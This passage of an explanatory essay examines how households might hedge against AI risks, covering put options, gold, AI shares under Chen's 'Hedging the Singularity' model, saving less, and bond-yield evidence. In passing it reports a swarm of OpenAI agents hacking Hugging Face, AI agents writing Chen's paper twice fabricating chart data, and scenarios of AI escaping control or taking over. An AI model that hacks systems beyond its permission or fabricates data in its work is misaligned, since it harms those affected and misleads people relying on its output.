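One episode in 2026 gives some evidence on whether arguments move prices. In February, Citrini Research published an imagined history in which AI displaces white-collar workers, consumer spending drops and the S&P 500 crashes. The Motley Fool's *Be ready for a savage stock market crash* (2026) reports that several shares mentioned in the post, including DoorDash and American Express, fell sharply on 23 February. If the post caused the fall, fiction was enough to persuade marginal investors, as Cowen would expect. In *Talking with Barry Ritholtz*, the economist Paul Krugman mentioned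 reports that the post had driven part of the drop but said he didn't know whether they were true.

In September, by contrast, the big American indices barely moved, even though events and arguments were clearly persuading some people. The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and politicians were also paying attention. The author Robert Wright told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, that politicians were paying attention mostly because a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

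Martin considers several reasons for the calm. Slower and more rational spending on AI might be good for markets, and one investor half-jokingly told her that protecting people from destructive agents could become a new industry. Investors might disbelieve the warnings and, like Burry, treat them as an odd kind of marketing. Or the danger might be real but impossible to hedge, so nobody trades on it.

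Cowen's inference fails if the danger can't be hedged, because investors who become convinced of it still have no reason to trade, as with Miller's asteroid. Investors would live through the Citrini scenario, though, so anyone who found it convincing had a reason to sell.

Fear of extinction can still lower share prices, though more slowly. Savers convinced of the risk would save less and spend more, which would raise interest rates and make future profits worth less today. Shapira concedes that Cowen has a point about interest rates. But this effect requires many savers to change their habits.

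### Prices that climb until the last day

Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the chance of doom at 50%, has his own reason to doubt that prices would fall in time. Shapira (2026), in *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air*, describes an "Icarus curve", in which AI is the best thing that has ever happened to the economy right up until it takes over. He also says that valuing shares on a doomer's assumptions gives a price of 20 times earnings, the same as the S&P 500's multiple of expected profits. A simple formula shows how that could happen:

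price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (*r* + *h* − *g*)

Here *r* is the yearly return that investors demand, *g* is the yearly growth of profits and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *r* is 8%, *g* is 3% and *h* is zero, shares sell for 20 times earnings. If investors come to believe that AI will raise *g* to 8% and *h* to 5%, shares still sell for 20 times earnings, because the effects of Yglesias's two beliefs cancel out. Share prices then rise with profits. Every investor could accept this risk of extinction without causing a crash, and the puts would expire worthless each year.

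Prices would be fragile in such a market, though. If expected growth slipped from 8% to 6%, or *h* rose from 5% to 7%, the ratio would drop to about 14, and share prices would fall by 29%. An index that started at 100 would fall to about 71, just above the put's strike of 70. The holder could make a good profit by selling the put during the panic, but would get nothing if it expired with the index at that level.

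The market fell in October 2026. *Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite was 8% below its 6 October peak by the start of November. *Platzt die KI-Blase?* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 had its worst month since March 2025. The warnings it collects, including one from Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, are about a bubble. These critics fear that AI will earn too little to justify the spending on it, which is almost the opposite of Shapira's fear. If such a bubble burst, puts could pay well even if no AI escaped control.

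### Gold, bonds and cybersecurity shares

Most savers have never bought an option, and the strategists whom reporters consulted in September 2026 mostly named more familiar havens. In Newmoney, John Longo, a finance professor and portfolio manager, suggests that investors might turn to gold, American government bonds and the Swiss franc. All three mainly protect against a warning crisis, when frightened people sell shares and buy whatever they consider safe. Bonds also depend on the government being able to pay. Martin notes that they stayed at their weakest levels in decades after the September warnings, which she takes as a sign that investors fear budget deficits more than AI.

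Gold coins in a safe do not depend on anyone honoring a claim, so they could hold some value in a takeover that people survived, if those people could still trade and the AI let them keep the gold. Shares in a gold fund lack this advantage because they are entries in a broker's records.

Cybersecurity shares are a hedge suited to a milder future, and their price already reflects much of the fear of AI hacking. CrowdStrike's shares had more than doubled in six months and stood at nearly 200 times forecast earnings, according to the Hindustan Times column. Shares that expensive could easily fall with the rest of the market in a crash.

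The most modest suggestion comes from Sarah Coles of the investment platform AJ Bell, who recommends keeping small stocks of essentials at home, and a little cash in case people temporarily lose access to their banks. Unlike a put or a bond, these would help during an outage.

### How long the warning lasts

Cowen's plan works only if investors become frightened while exchanges and clearing houses still function. The put holder must then have time to sell the puts, collect the money and spend it. Critics have focused on whether the holder could collect, and less on whether there would be time to spend the money.

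Suppose a crisis cuts the household's spending from $80,000 a year to about $27,000, where *m* is 3. The household collects $200,000 from its puts and spends it evenly over the time that remains. If utility is logarithmic, as assumed earlier, the average value of each dollar depends heavily on how much time remains.

| Time left to spend the money | Average value of each dollar | Yearly chance of a crash at which the puts break even |
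|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Two years | 1.2 | 4.0% |
| One year | 0.9 | 5.8% |
| One month | 0.15 | 33% |

Even with ten years left, the average is below 3, so the 1.7% threshold applies only to the first few dollars of protection. With one month left, the household can't use most of the money well. An altruist could do better by sending it to much poorer people, as Cowen suggested, but the recipients would have no more time than anyone else.

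The warning period also starts later for a put holder than for someone who follows AI closely. The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026 and the AI companies' warnings came in September, but the Nasdaq Composite kept its gains and did not peak until October. The value of the puts depends on the time between when marginal investors get scared and when people lose control. If that is several years, the plan makes sense for anyone who thinks the yearly odds of a crash are above the threshold. If it is a few weeks, the puts are worth very little, however likely a takeover is.

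## The case for owning AI stocks

In displacement, households lose income to the owners of AI, so the natural protection is to become one of those owners. A company that needs fewer workers pays less in wages and keeps more as profit. A put option doesn't help someone who loses a job to AI while the stock market soars. Adam Gleave's shares in companies that stand to gain from AI are a hedge against displacement. In Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025), several sources joked that people should invest as a hedge against losing their own livelihoods.

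### Displacement risk before AI

Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012) worked out a general version of this idea in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, long before the current boom. They modelled an economy of overlapping generations in which innovation hurts people who are already working and investing, a danger they call displacement risk. New competitors reduce existing firms' profits, and new methods make older workers' skills less valuable. Older people can't insure themselves by buying a stake in the winners, because many of the winners have not yet entered the economy.

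In such an economy, investors should pay extra for shares that do well when innovation speeds up. Growth shares, whose prices rest on profits expected far in the future, do this to some extent, so their owners accept a lower average return. This would help explain why cheap "value" shares have historically earned more than growth shares. Gârleanu and colleagues used differences in consumption between generations to estimate the size of the risk, and the estimates supported the model.

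### A sudden displacement

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) replaces this gradual process with a single shock, a severe form of displacement that Chen calls a "negative AI singularity". In this scenario, a sudden leap in AI productivity takes income and consumption away from the typical investor. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the body of the paper, which affects how far one should trust it.

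The household in the model starts with a share of the economy's total consumption, and owners of private AI capital consume the rest. Each year, a singularity occurs with probability *p*, and a fraction ξ of singularities kill everyone. In the others, total consumption rises by 50%, but the household's share halves (the displacement factor, φ, is 0.5). The household then consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before.

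Two kinds of stocks trade publicly, AI stocks and all others. AI stocks start with 15% of all dividends. A singularity closes a fifth of the gap between that figure and 100%, raising it to 32%. The other stocks' portion falls from 85% to 68%, but total dividends are larger.

The last part of the argument is that households cannot buy some AI equity, such as founders' stakes and shares in unlisted companies. Owning it would let them share in the gains and escape displacement. They bid up the price of public AI shares instead, because those are the nearest substitute.

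### The calculation

Chen sets risk aversion, γ, at 4. The formula for the marginal value of a dollar then gives

*m* = (1 ÷ 0.75)⁴ ≈ 3.16.

A dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the singularity as it would be without one. Dividends change as follows:

- AI shares: 1.5 × (32 ÷ 15) = 3.2 times their former level
- Other shares: 1.5 × (68 ÷ 85) = 1.2 times their former level

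Multiplying each payout by 3.16 gives its value to the household. In a singularity, AI dividends are worth 10.1 times as much to the household as before, and other dividends 3.8 times as much. Both kinds of share are hedges in this model because both pay more when the household has less, but AI shares are the stronger hedge.

A price-dividend ratio is the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend. For the other shares, the ratio takes only a few steps. The household values next year's consumption 4% less than this year's. In an ordinary year dividends grow by 2%, but so does consumption, which makes each dollar less valuable. Together these effects turn $1 of dividends today into 0.96 × 1.02⁻³, or about 90.5 cents of value next year. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no extinction, each year's dividend is worth

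0.905 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3.8) ≈ 0.930

of the one before. Adding up all future years gives 0.930 ÷ (1 − 0.930), a price of about 13.3 times the dividend. Without any chance of a singularity, both kinds of share would sell for about 9.5 times.

AI shares need more care. The first singularity more than doubles their share of dividends, but a second would raise it only from 32% to about 46%, and later ones would add less still. Treating every singularity like the first would produce a ratio of about 76. Chen's figure of 26.5 comes from following the dividend share through each step. His results include these:

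| Yearly chance of a singularity | Singularities that end in extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ÷ other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Extinction risk lowers the prices of both AI shares and other shares, since no one collects dividends afterwards. It lowers the price of AI shares more, because more of their value comes from singularities that people survive. When a fifth of singularities end in extinction, AI shares lose 23% of their value and other shares 10%. If every singularity were fatal, AI shares would lose their premium, and both would sell for about 8.6 times their dividends. People who fear AI mainly because it might kill them therefore have less reason to pay extra for AI shares than people who fear it will take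 their jobs.

### What the hedge costs

The high price of AI shares lowers their return in years without a singularity. If the chance of a singularity is 1% and there is no extinction, Chen's prices imply that AI shares return about 5.8% in an ordinary year and other shares 9.7%. In a singularity, $100 of AI shares becomes about $252, and $100 of other shares becomes about $132. An investor who moves $100 from other shares to AI shares gives up roughly $3.80 in each ordinary year for a 1% chance of an extra $120.

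This trade breaks even when *m* is 3.16 because prices in the model settle where the typical household is indifferent between a little more of one share and a little more of the other. The premium is therefore a reason for investors to buy only if they are more exposed than the typical household or think displacement is more likely. Other investors have reason to hold fewer AI shares than average.

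The investor in the running example has an *m* of 2 in displacement and should hold fewer AI stocks if displacement has a 1% yearly chance. But that investor gives displacement a 25% chance over ten years, or about 2.8% a year, and at that rate an *m* of 1.1 is enough. If market prices reflected a 1% yearly chance, the investor should buy.

Households might not be able to buy enough AI shares to offset what they lose to displacement. Suppose displacement cuts a household's annual spending by a quarter, from $80,000 to $60,000. At a price of 26.5 times dividends, $100,000 of AI shares pays about $3,800 a year before displacement and $12,100 after. Replacing the lost $20,000 with the extra dividends would take about $240,000 of AI shares, or three years of the household's original spending. A couple near retirement might have that much, but a 25-year-old whose career is most at risk almost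 certainly doesn't.

### Why a household might prefer to stop AI

Chen's model also implies that some calls to slow AI come from people who face a loss they can't insure against. In the paper's example, 70% of the singularities that people survive more than double a household's consumption, while the rest cut it by a quarter. The household can block AI development by giving up 1% of its consumption forever, and it chooses to do so. If it could buy the private stakes, its consumption would rise by half in either case, and it would let development go ahead.

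However, the example uses a γ of 10, while the share prices were calculated with a γ of 4. If γ is 4 and extinction is left out, the household would accept the gamble even if blocking AI were free. The result therefore applies only to very risk-averse people.

Extinction causes a more serious problem. Chen says in his preface that Proposition 3, which is behind this result, is incorrect as written and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. The utility formula gives every level of consumption a negative score, but this part of the paper scores extinction at zero, so extinction ranks above the best possible life. The pricing section instead sets consumption after extinction to zero, which would make extinction infinitely bad. The result may describe opposition to job losses, but it can't help anyone decide whether to block a technology that might kill people.

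Government transfers could partly replace the hedge. Suppose a singularity multiplied output by ten but cut the household's share to a twentieth of its former size, halving the household's consumption. A 30% tax on the AI owners' consumption, with 27% of the revenue wasted, would instead raise the household's consumption to 3.5 times its old level. Investors who expect such a tax should use a much lower *m*, and have less reason to pay extra for AI shares. The model does not address whether governments would pass the tax.

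### A paper mostly written by AI

Chen wrote a set of tests and an outline of about a page and a half. Agents running Claude then wrote, checked and rewrote the paper in a loop. Chen chose the best of five drafts, ran the loop until he was satisfied and corrected a few errors by hand. His records show that the agents twice had to replace fabricated data in the opening chart. He also says they missed the flaw in Proposition 3, which came from his outline.

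None of this makes the pricing result wrong, and the arithmetic is correct. But the assumed 50% jump in output, halved share and leap in AI dividends are illustrative numbers, not estimates. The paper compares the resulting premium with the Nasdaq, which has risen roughly 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. The comparison is loose because both indices contain many AI companies and much of the difference comes from faster earnings growth.

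The model also assumes that property law keeps working. Shareholders still collect dividends after every singularity that people survive, so *k* is 1. This assumption is reasonable for displacement but not for a takeover, where the AI might not pay anyone.

### What share prices and hiring show

A good displacement hedge must rise in value when AI advances. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) tested something close to this in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, using records from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. They measured each company's exposure by how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in AI use between January 2024 and April 2026. Around releases of leading AI models, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days.

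The average returns are harder to reconcile with Chen's account. If investors were paying extra for a hedge, exposed shares should earn less than others in ordinary times. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed fifth of companies beat the least exposed fifth by 0.6 percentage points a week, or about 31 points a year. The gap was still 0.34 points a week after excluding the weeks when leading models came out.

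This is evidence against a large hedging premium, but not strong evidence. The sample covers little more than two years, during which investors may have kept learning that AI would matter more than they had thought. Even a hedge earns high returns while investors are raising their estimates of its value. A gap of 31 points a year is also far too large to be a normal reward for risk, so there is little reason to expect it to continue.

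In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers combined the OpenRouter records with 34.8 million American job advertisements. They measured each company's exposure to AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, by how much its shares rose with the use of agents. More exposed companies later advertised fewer jobs. One standard deviation more exposure predicted 2.1% lower growth in advertisements over six months, and 4.7% lower growth after a major release of Anthropic's coding agent in September 2025. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not fall.

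Of all the evidence, this comes closest to showing the trade-off behind the hedge, because it links gains for shareholders to fewer job openings. It still falls well short of Chen's scenario, since fewer job advertisements at some companies need not mean lower household income, and workers may find jobs elsewhere.

The winners may include companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) compared firms by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a portfolio that bought the most exposed firms and sold the least exposed earned 0.44% a day. An ordinary index fund owns many of the more exposed firms, so a saver who holds such a fund already has some of this hedge.

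### When wages and shares fall together

The hedge works best for people whose pay falls when AI succeeds. Employees of AI companies have the opposite exposure. Fortune (2026) describes a young worker whose salary, bonus, career and company stock all depend on the same market story, so the worker can lose both job and savings at once. Selling some of that stock would reduce this worker's risk.

In *A simple point about diversification* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Tyler Cowen observed that AI risk now affects both people's portfolios and their earning power, though the two effects may partly offset each other. He half-seriously suggested buying lots of Nvidia while preparing for a consulting career that doesn't involve AI, in case the shares disappoint. Cowen expects investors to avoid such a large bet on one technology, making the shares cheaper and raising their average return. Chen expects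 investors to pay more for them, because he and Cowen have different dangers in mind. AI shares should be cheap if people mainly fear that AI will fail, since the shares would lose money in that bad future, but expensive if people fear that AI will succeed and take their wages.

Even AI that succeeds could hurt shareholders. Workers who lose their pay buy less, and a firm that replaces its staff doesn't account for this lost spending. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) argues that displacement can therefore lead to more displacement if AI removes work faster than it creates new tasks for people. Companies that sell to households would then lose revenue and might spend less on AI. Chen's model excludes this possibility because in it, total consumption always rises in a singularity that people survive.

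### AI shares could fall first

Professional investors were fairly relaxed when Jacob Coxon's warning about extinction spread in September 2026. In *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked S&P analyst Naveen Sarma whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse, and he answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought such powerful models might even be good for AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to spend money defending against them. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure, such as the faulty software update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value.

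The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck about a different fear, that talk of doom could prompt the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute the other shareholders. That would make the hedge less effective even if AI profits arrived as expected. A government that wanted to help displaced workers might well take the money from AI shareholders, including workers who had bought shares for protection.

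The more immediate problem is that AI shares could fall before displacement arrives. Amid fears of an AI bubble, the Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October. After the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, they were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

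Many people can't wait for share prices to recover after a crash. In Rational Reminder's *When Stock Crashes Matter for Long-Term Investors*, Patrick Adams discusses American tax records in which high-income households sell shares during crashes. Their incomes tend to fall at the same time, and most of their savings are hard to turn into cash. A household that sells its AI shares in a slump to pay the mortgage loses money on the hedge and won't own it when displacement comes. Anyone who buys AI shares as a hedge therefore needs enough cash to get through a slump without selling.

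### Profits that the public cannot buy

Much of the gain from AI has gone to people who owned shares before the public could buy them. Matthew Yglesias bought Nvidia on the advice of people worried about AI safety. He didn't take another of their tips, to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. For most people, a job there was the only way to get its stock.

This changed on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to list on a stock exchange. It sold shares at $83, and they closed that day at $97.17. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) values the shares outstanding at about $1.1 trillion, so the offering of about 980 million shares was roughly 7% of the total. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before selling all their shares. OpenAI remains private, and Khaleej Times'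 *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that it is considering a listing in 2027.

As more private AI equity is listed, households can hedge more directly, which weakens Chen's central assumption and should shrink the premium on other AI shares. If households were fully hedged, AI shares would have a ratio of about 9.1 under his method and other shares 8.8, which is almost no premium. But a listing can't give the public the gains that earlier owners have already made, and nobody can buy shares in a company that doesn't exist yet. If the AI that displaces workers comes from a firm founded in 2028, today's AI shares might lose value too.

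Investor enthusiasm also sets the starting prices of new listings. In a study by the investment firm Truist, cited in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), more than half of 32 giant offerings fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. An investor who wants the hedge for the next decade has little reason to buy in the first week.

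### Paying for the danger

Some people refuse to buy AI shares because they think the money would help build the AI they fear. Most trades only pass money from one shareholder to another, but in a new offering the money goes to the company. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, for about $79 billion, and raised another $26 billion privately. According to The Tech Portal, it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. People who bought in the offering therefore helped pay for larger AI systems, while those who bought from them the next day helped only indirectly, by supporting a share price that makes it easier for the company to raise money again.

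One household's purchase makes no measurable difference, as James Miller argued about small investors, but combined purchases do. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) includes a model in which many small households save by investing in AI capacity. Each household treats the danger to the whole economy as fixed, even though the danger depends on the total amount of AI capacity, which their combined savings determine. Chen's model leaves this effect out, because the yearly chance of a singularity stays at 1% however much people invest. It would therefore overstate the value of a hedge that brought displacement closer.

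Many savers never choose whether to invest in AI. An opinion article in Institutional Investor objects to using workers' pension money to finance data centres that may help to displace those workers, and that employ only 20 to 50 people once built. Index funds buy shares automatically, and the analytics firm Intropic estimates that by the end of the year they will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered, according to Khaleej Times.

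Buying shares also gives the public little control over safety. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors. None of this changes the hedge's value to a purely self-interested investor. Altruists have to weigh these concerns, though some hold AI shares so that they will have more money for safety work if AI advances quickly.

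Owning AI shares has another drawback, wherever the money goes. It gives people a reason to want AI companies to grow and to oppose rules that would slow them. Chen's model treats this as an advantage of hedging, because households protected from displacement stop trying to block a technology that makes the economy richer. The paper calls such development efficient, but it counts only the gains from singularities that people survive. Developing the technology also brings a yearly risk of extinction that blocking it would avoid, so the hedge could weaken opposition among people who have good reason to object.

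## The case for spending sooner and saving less

Puts, gold and AI shares are all ways to set aside money today for a later year. People who doubt that year will come can spend the money now instead. Nate Soares stopped paying into his pension because he thinks AI will probably kill everyone. Elon Musk expects AI to make everyone so rich that saving becomes pointless. According to Dagens PS, Olivia Mitchell of Wharton's pension research centre replied that greater wealth does not guarantee everyone a share. But if either man is right, a dollar saved today will be of no use to its owner. Economists can describe both forecasts with one formula.

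### Why a chance of extinction acts like impatience

An impatient person would rather have a good meal this year than the same meal next year. A perfectly patient person with a 2.5% chance of dying in between should lean the same way, because there is a 2.5% chance that nobody eats the second meal. The formula puts the two motives side by side:

*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g*

- *r* is the real interest rate, the yearly return on a safe loan after inflation.
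- ρ is time preference, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later.
- *h* is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ is risk aversion, as in the formula for *m*.
- *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption.

The last term accounts for the fact that people who expect to be richer get less from an extra dollar later. For a single person, *r* is the return that makes saving just worthwhile. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, *g* at 2% and no risk of extinction, *r* is 3%.

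The Irish Times asked whether a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 is a reason to skip the pension. From autumn 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.2 years, and a constant risk of 2.5% a year over that period leaves a 90% chance of survival. Adding that yearly risk raises the required return from 3% to 5.5%.

That is the right figure for money the saver plans to spend around 2030. For a pension 30 years away, the right figure depends on whether the danger continues after 2030. If it passes at the end of that year, the 10% averages only 0.35 points a year over the 30 years. If it continues at 2.5% a year, there is a 47% chance that anyone is alive to draw the pension.

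Suppose a household with logarithmic utility will live only on its savings in retirement, and would save 15% of its income if there were no risk of extinction. The table shows how much it should save as that risk rises.

| Chance of extinction before retirement | Share of income to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.7% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 70% | 5.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.02% |

A contributor to *how much money should we be saving for retirement*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar rule of thumb. People would estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of the normal amount. The contributor adds that the right figure is probably somewhat higher, as it is in the table, and that savings are worth more to people who expect to lose their jobs to AI soon.

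That exception matters a great deal because the table assumes that survivors live as they would have without AI, while in the running example many of them are worse off. A dollar of government bonds was worth $1.31 to that investor when the chance of extinction was 4%. If the probabilities of the other states shrink in proportion as that chance rises, the bonds are still worth more than a dollar until it reaches about 27%. Below that level, the investor's fears about AI, taken together, are a reason to save more.

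### What interest rates should show

If many people wanted to spend sooner, lenders would become scarce and borrowers would have to pay more. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that both safe and unsafe AI should raise real interest rates. They define safe AI as technology that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year, and unsafe AI as technology that causes human extinction. In the blog post that preceded the paper, they show that if *g* rises from 2% to 30% in the example above, the real rate rises from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%.

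Rates were far below that level when they wrote. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%. The authors thought either investors were right that transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years, or bond prices were badly wrong. If prices were wrong, a philanthropist could borrow cheaply to pay for safety work, and anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise. The authors estimated the potential profit at $1 trillion in American government bonds alone.

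An investor can make that bet by selling long-term bonds short. If the yield on a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at maturity rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, its price falls by about a quarter. Like Cowen's puts, the trade works only if other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings.

In their 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues support the growth half of the argument with several kinds of data. They compare yields on American, British, Australian and Canadian inflation-linked bonds with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years, using records that begin between 1985 and 1999. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. They also estimate real rates in 89 countries by subtracting professional forecasters' inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields. Finally, they use surprises in the value of new patents to isolate changes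 in expected growth, and again find a clear link with real rates. The four-country comparison is weaker than it looks, because the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together. None of the data comes from an economy growing at close to 30% a year.

There is less evidence for the claim that people would save less if they expected extinction. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of interest rates under a threat to all human life, so they turned to studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show what happens when everyone faces the same danger.

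The test is weaker still if the danger is concentrated in a few years. A 10% chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would add about 2.5 percentage points to the yield of a bond that matures then, but only 0.35 points to that of a 30-year bond. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect decades of danger or explosive growth, but poor evidence about whether they expect a brief period of risk. Short-term rates would rise more, but they also move with central bank policy and the business cycle.

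### Why rates could stay low

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring new goods as well as more of what people already buy. More of the same goods makes extra dollars less valuable, since a third car adds little to a household's life. But if AI produced a treatment that added decades of healthy life, even very rich people might want more money to pay for it, and so would have a reason to keep saving. In the formula, this lowers the effective γ. New goods have appeared throughout history, and they seem to have slowed the fall in the value of an extra dollar without stopping it. The objection is therefore a reason to be less confident in the interest-rate test, but not to abandon it. It also doesn't change *h*, because people have no reason to save for a treatment if they don't expect to live long enough to buy it.

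Interest rates could also move because people are competing for wealth before AI arrives, though the direction depends on who can buy what. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over human work and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented. In the model, this competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

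Maresca's second paper, which Blockworks describes, reaches the opposite result. In it, people who live on wages and cannot invest in risky assets respond to the threat by saving heavily. The safe interest rate drops almost to zero, even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Under the formula, with ρ at 1% and γ at 1, workers who expect their own consumption to shrink by 2% a year would accept a return of −1%, however fast the whole economy grew.

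Chow and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that asset prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so if only a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend early would still dominate. That is persuasive if the elite sets the price of safe bonds, but much less so if the elite mostly holds shares and worried workers are buying the bonds. They also accept that the prospect of a disaster people would survive can lower real interest rates, because people save as a precaution. Fear of an AI takeover that people survive could therefore offset some of the effect of fearing extinction.

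The evidence from interest rates was still inconclusive in 2026. One question in the Mercatus Center's March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), was why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in rates. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi say that a 2026 version of the Chow paper gives uncertainty a larger role. If AI makes future consumption harder to predict, cautious people save more and rates fall.

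### Bond yields around model releases

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied changes in American government bond yields, rather than their level, around 15 AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and were still down 15 trading days later.

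Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) is a later and larger study. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released models. Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and the fall lasted about six weeks after a release. Many releases came close together, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate their effects.

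To check whether chance could explain the result, they drew random dates from the same calendar years 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. They then corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. Movements this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

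The authors also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only in the first group. This makes coincidence less likely, since random market news should not line up with changes in AI forecasts.

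On the simplest reading, the average release led investors to lower their forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because γ is set at 2. An extreme outcome here means either extinction or limitless abundance, so we can't use bond yields to tell whether investors expect what Soares forecasts or what Musk does.

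A further test suggests that changing fears of extinction were not the only cause. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did move around the releases, though the evidence is only marginally significant for most maturities.

Several other explanations fit. AI news might lead worried workers to buy bonds, as in Maresca's second model, or enrich wealthy households that save most of what they gain. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, in which faster productivity growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the cost of insuring American government debt for five years. This is weak evidence against that explanation, though the price of a five-year contract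 might not reflect improvements further in the future.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that bond yields fell after companies released closed models, which they keep on their own computers, but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely. Bond investors have not responded to new models as if extinction had come closer, and someone who shorted bonds to profit from that fear would have lost money on the average release so far.

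### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A pessimist who correctly bets on extinction can benefit only if the optimist pays at the start. The pessimist then repays a larger sum later if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan has such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start of the 13-year bet, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030 if humanity still exists.

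This is a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, which the borrower repays only if humanity survives. For someone who would otherwise consider 3% a fair rate, the terms are attractive if the chance of extinction over the 13 years exceeds about 27%.

The arrangement is flawed because the pessimist benefits only by spending the money, while the optimist wants assurance that the pessimist can repay it in 2030. A pessimist who keeps enough cash to repay the debt gains nothing from the advance. One suggested remedy is to let the pessimist repay a year after the deadline, using that year's earnings. Critics answer that this only moves the date of the bet. It does let someone with a steady income spend the whole advance, but it would not help someone who had lost their job to an AI.

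Banks offer much the same trade without the argument about AI. Suppose a pessimist borrows $10,000 until the end of 2030 at 3% above inflation. The debt grows to about $11,320, and a 10% chance of extinction cuts the expected repayment to about $10,190, which is still more than the amount borrowed. The borrower must also repay in displacement and in a warning crisis, when money is scarce. The investor in the running example valued a dollar of bonds at $1.31, so promising to repay a dollar costs that investor $1.31. Borrowing is therefore the opposite of a hedge for anyone who fears the futures that people survive.

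### Betting on protective laws

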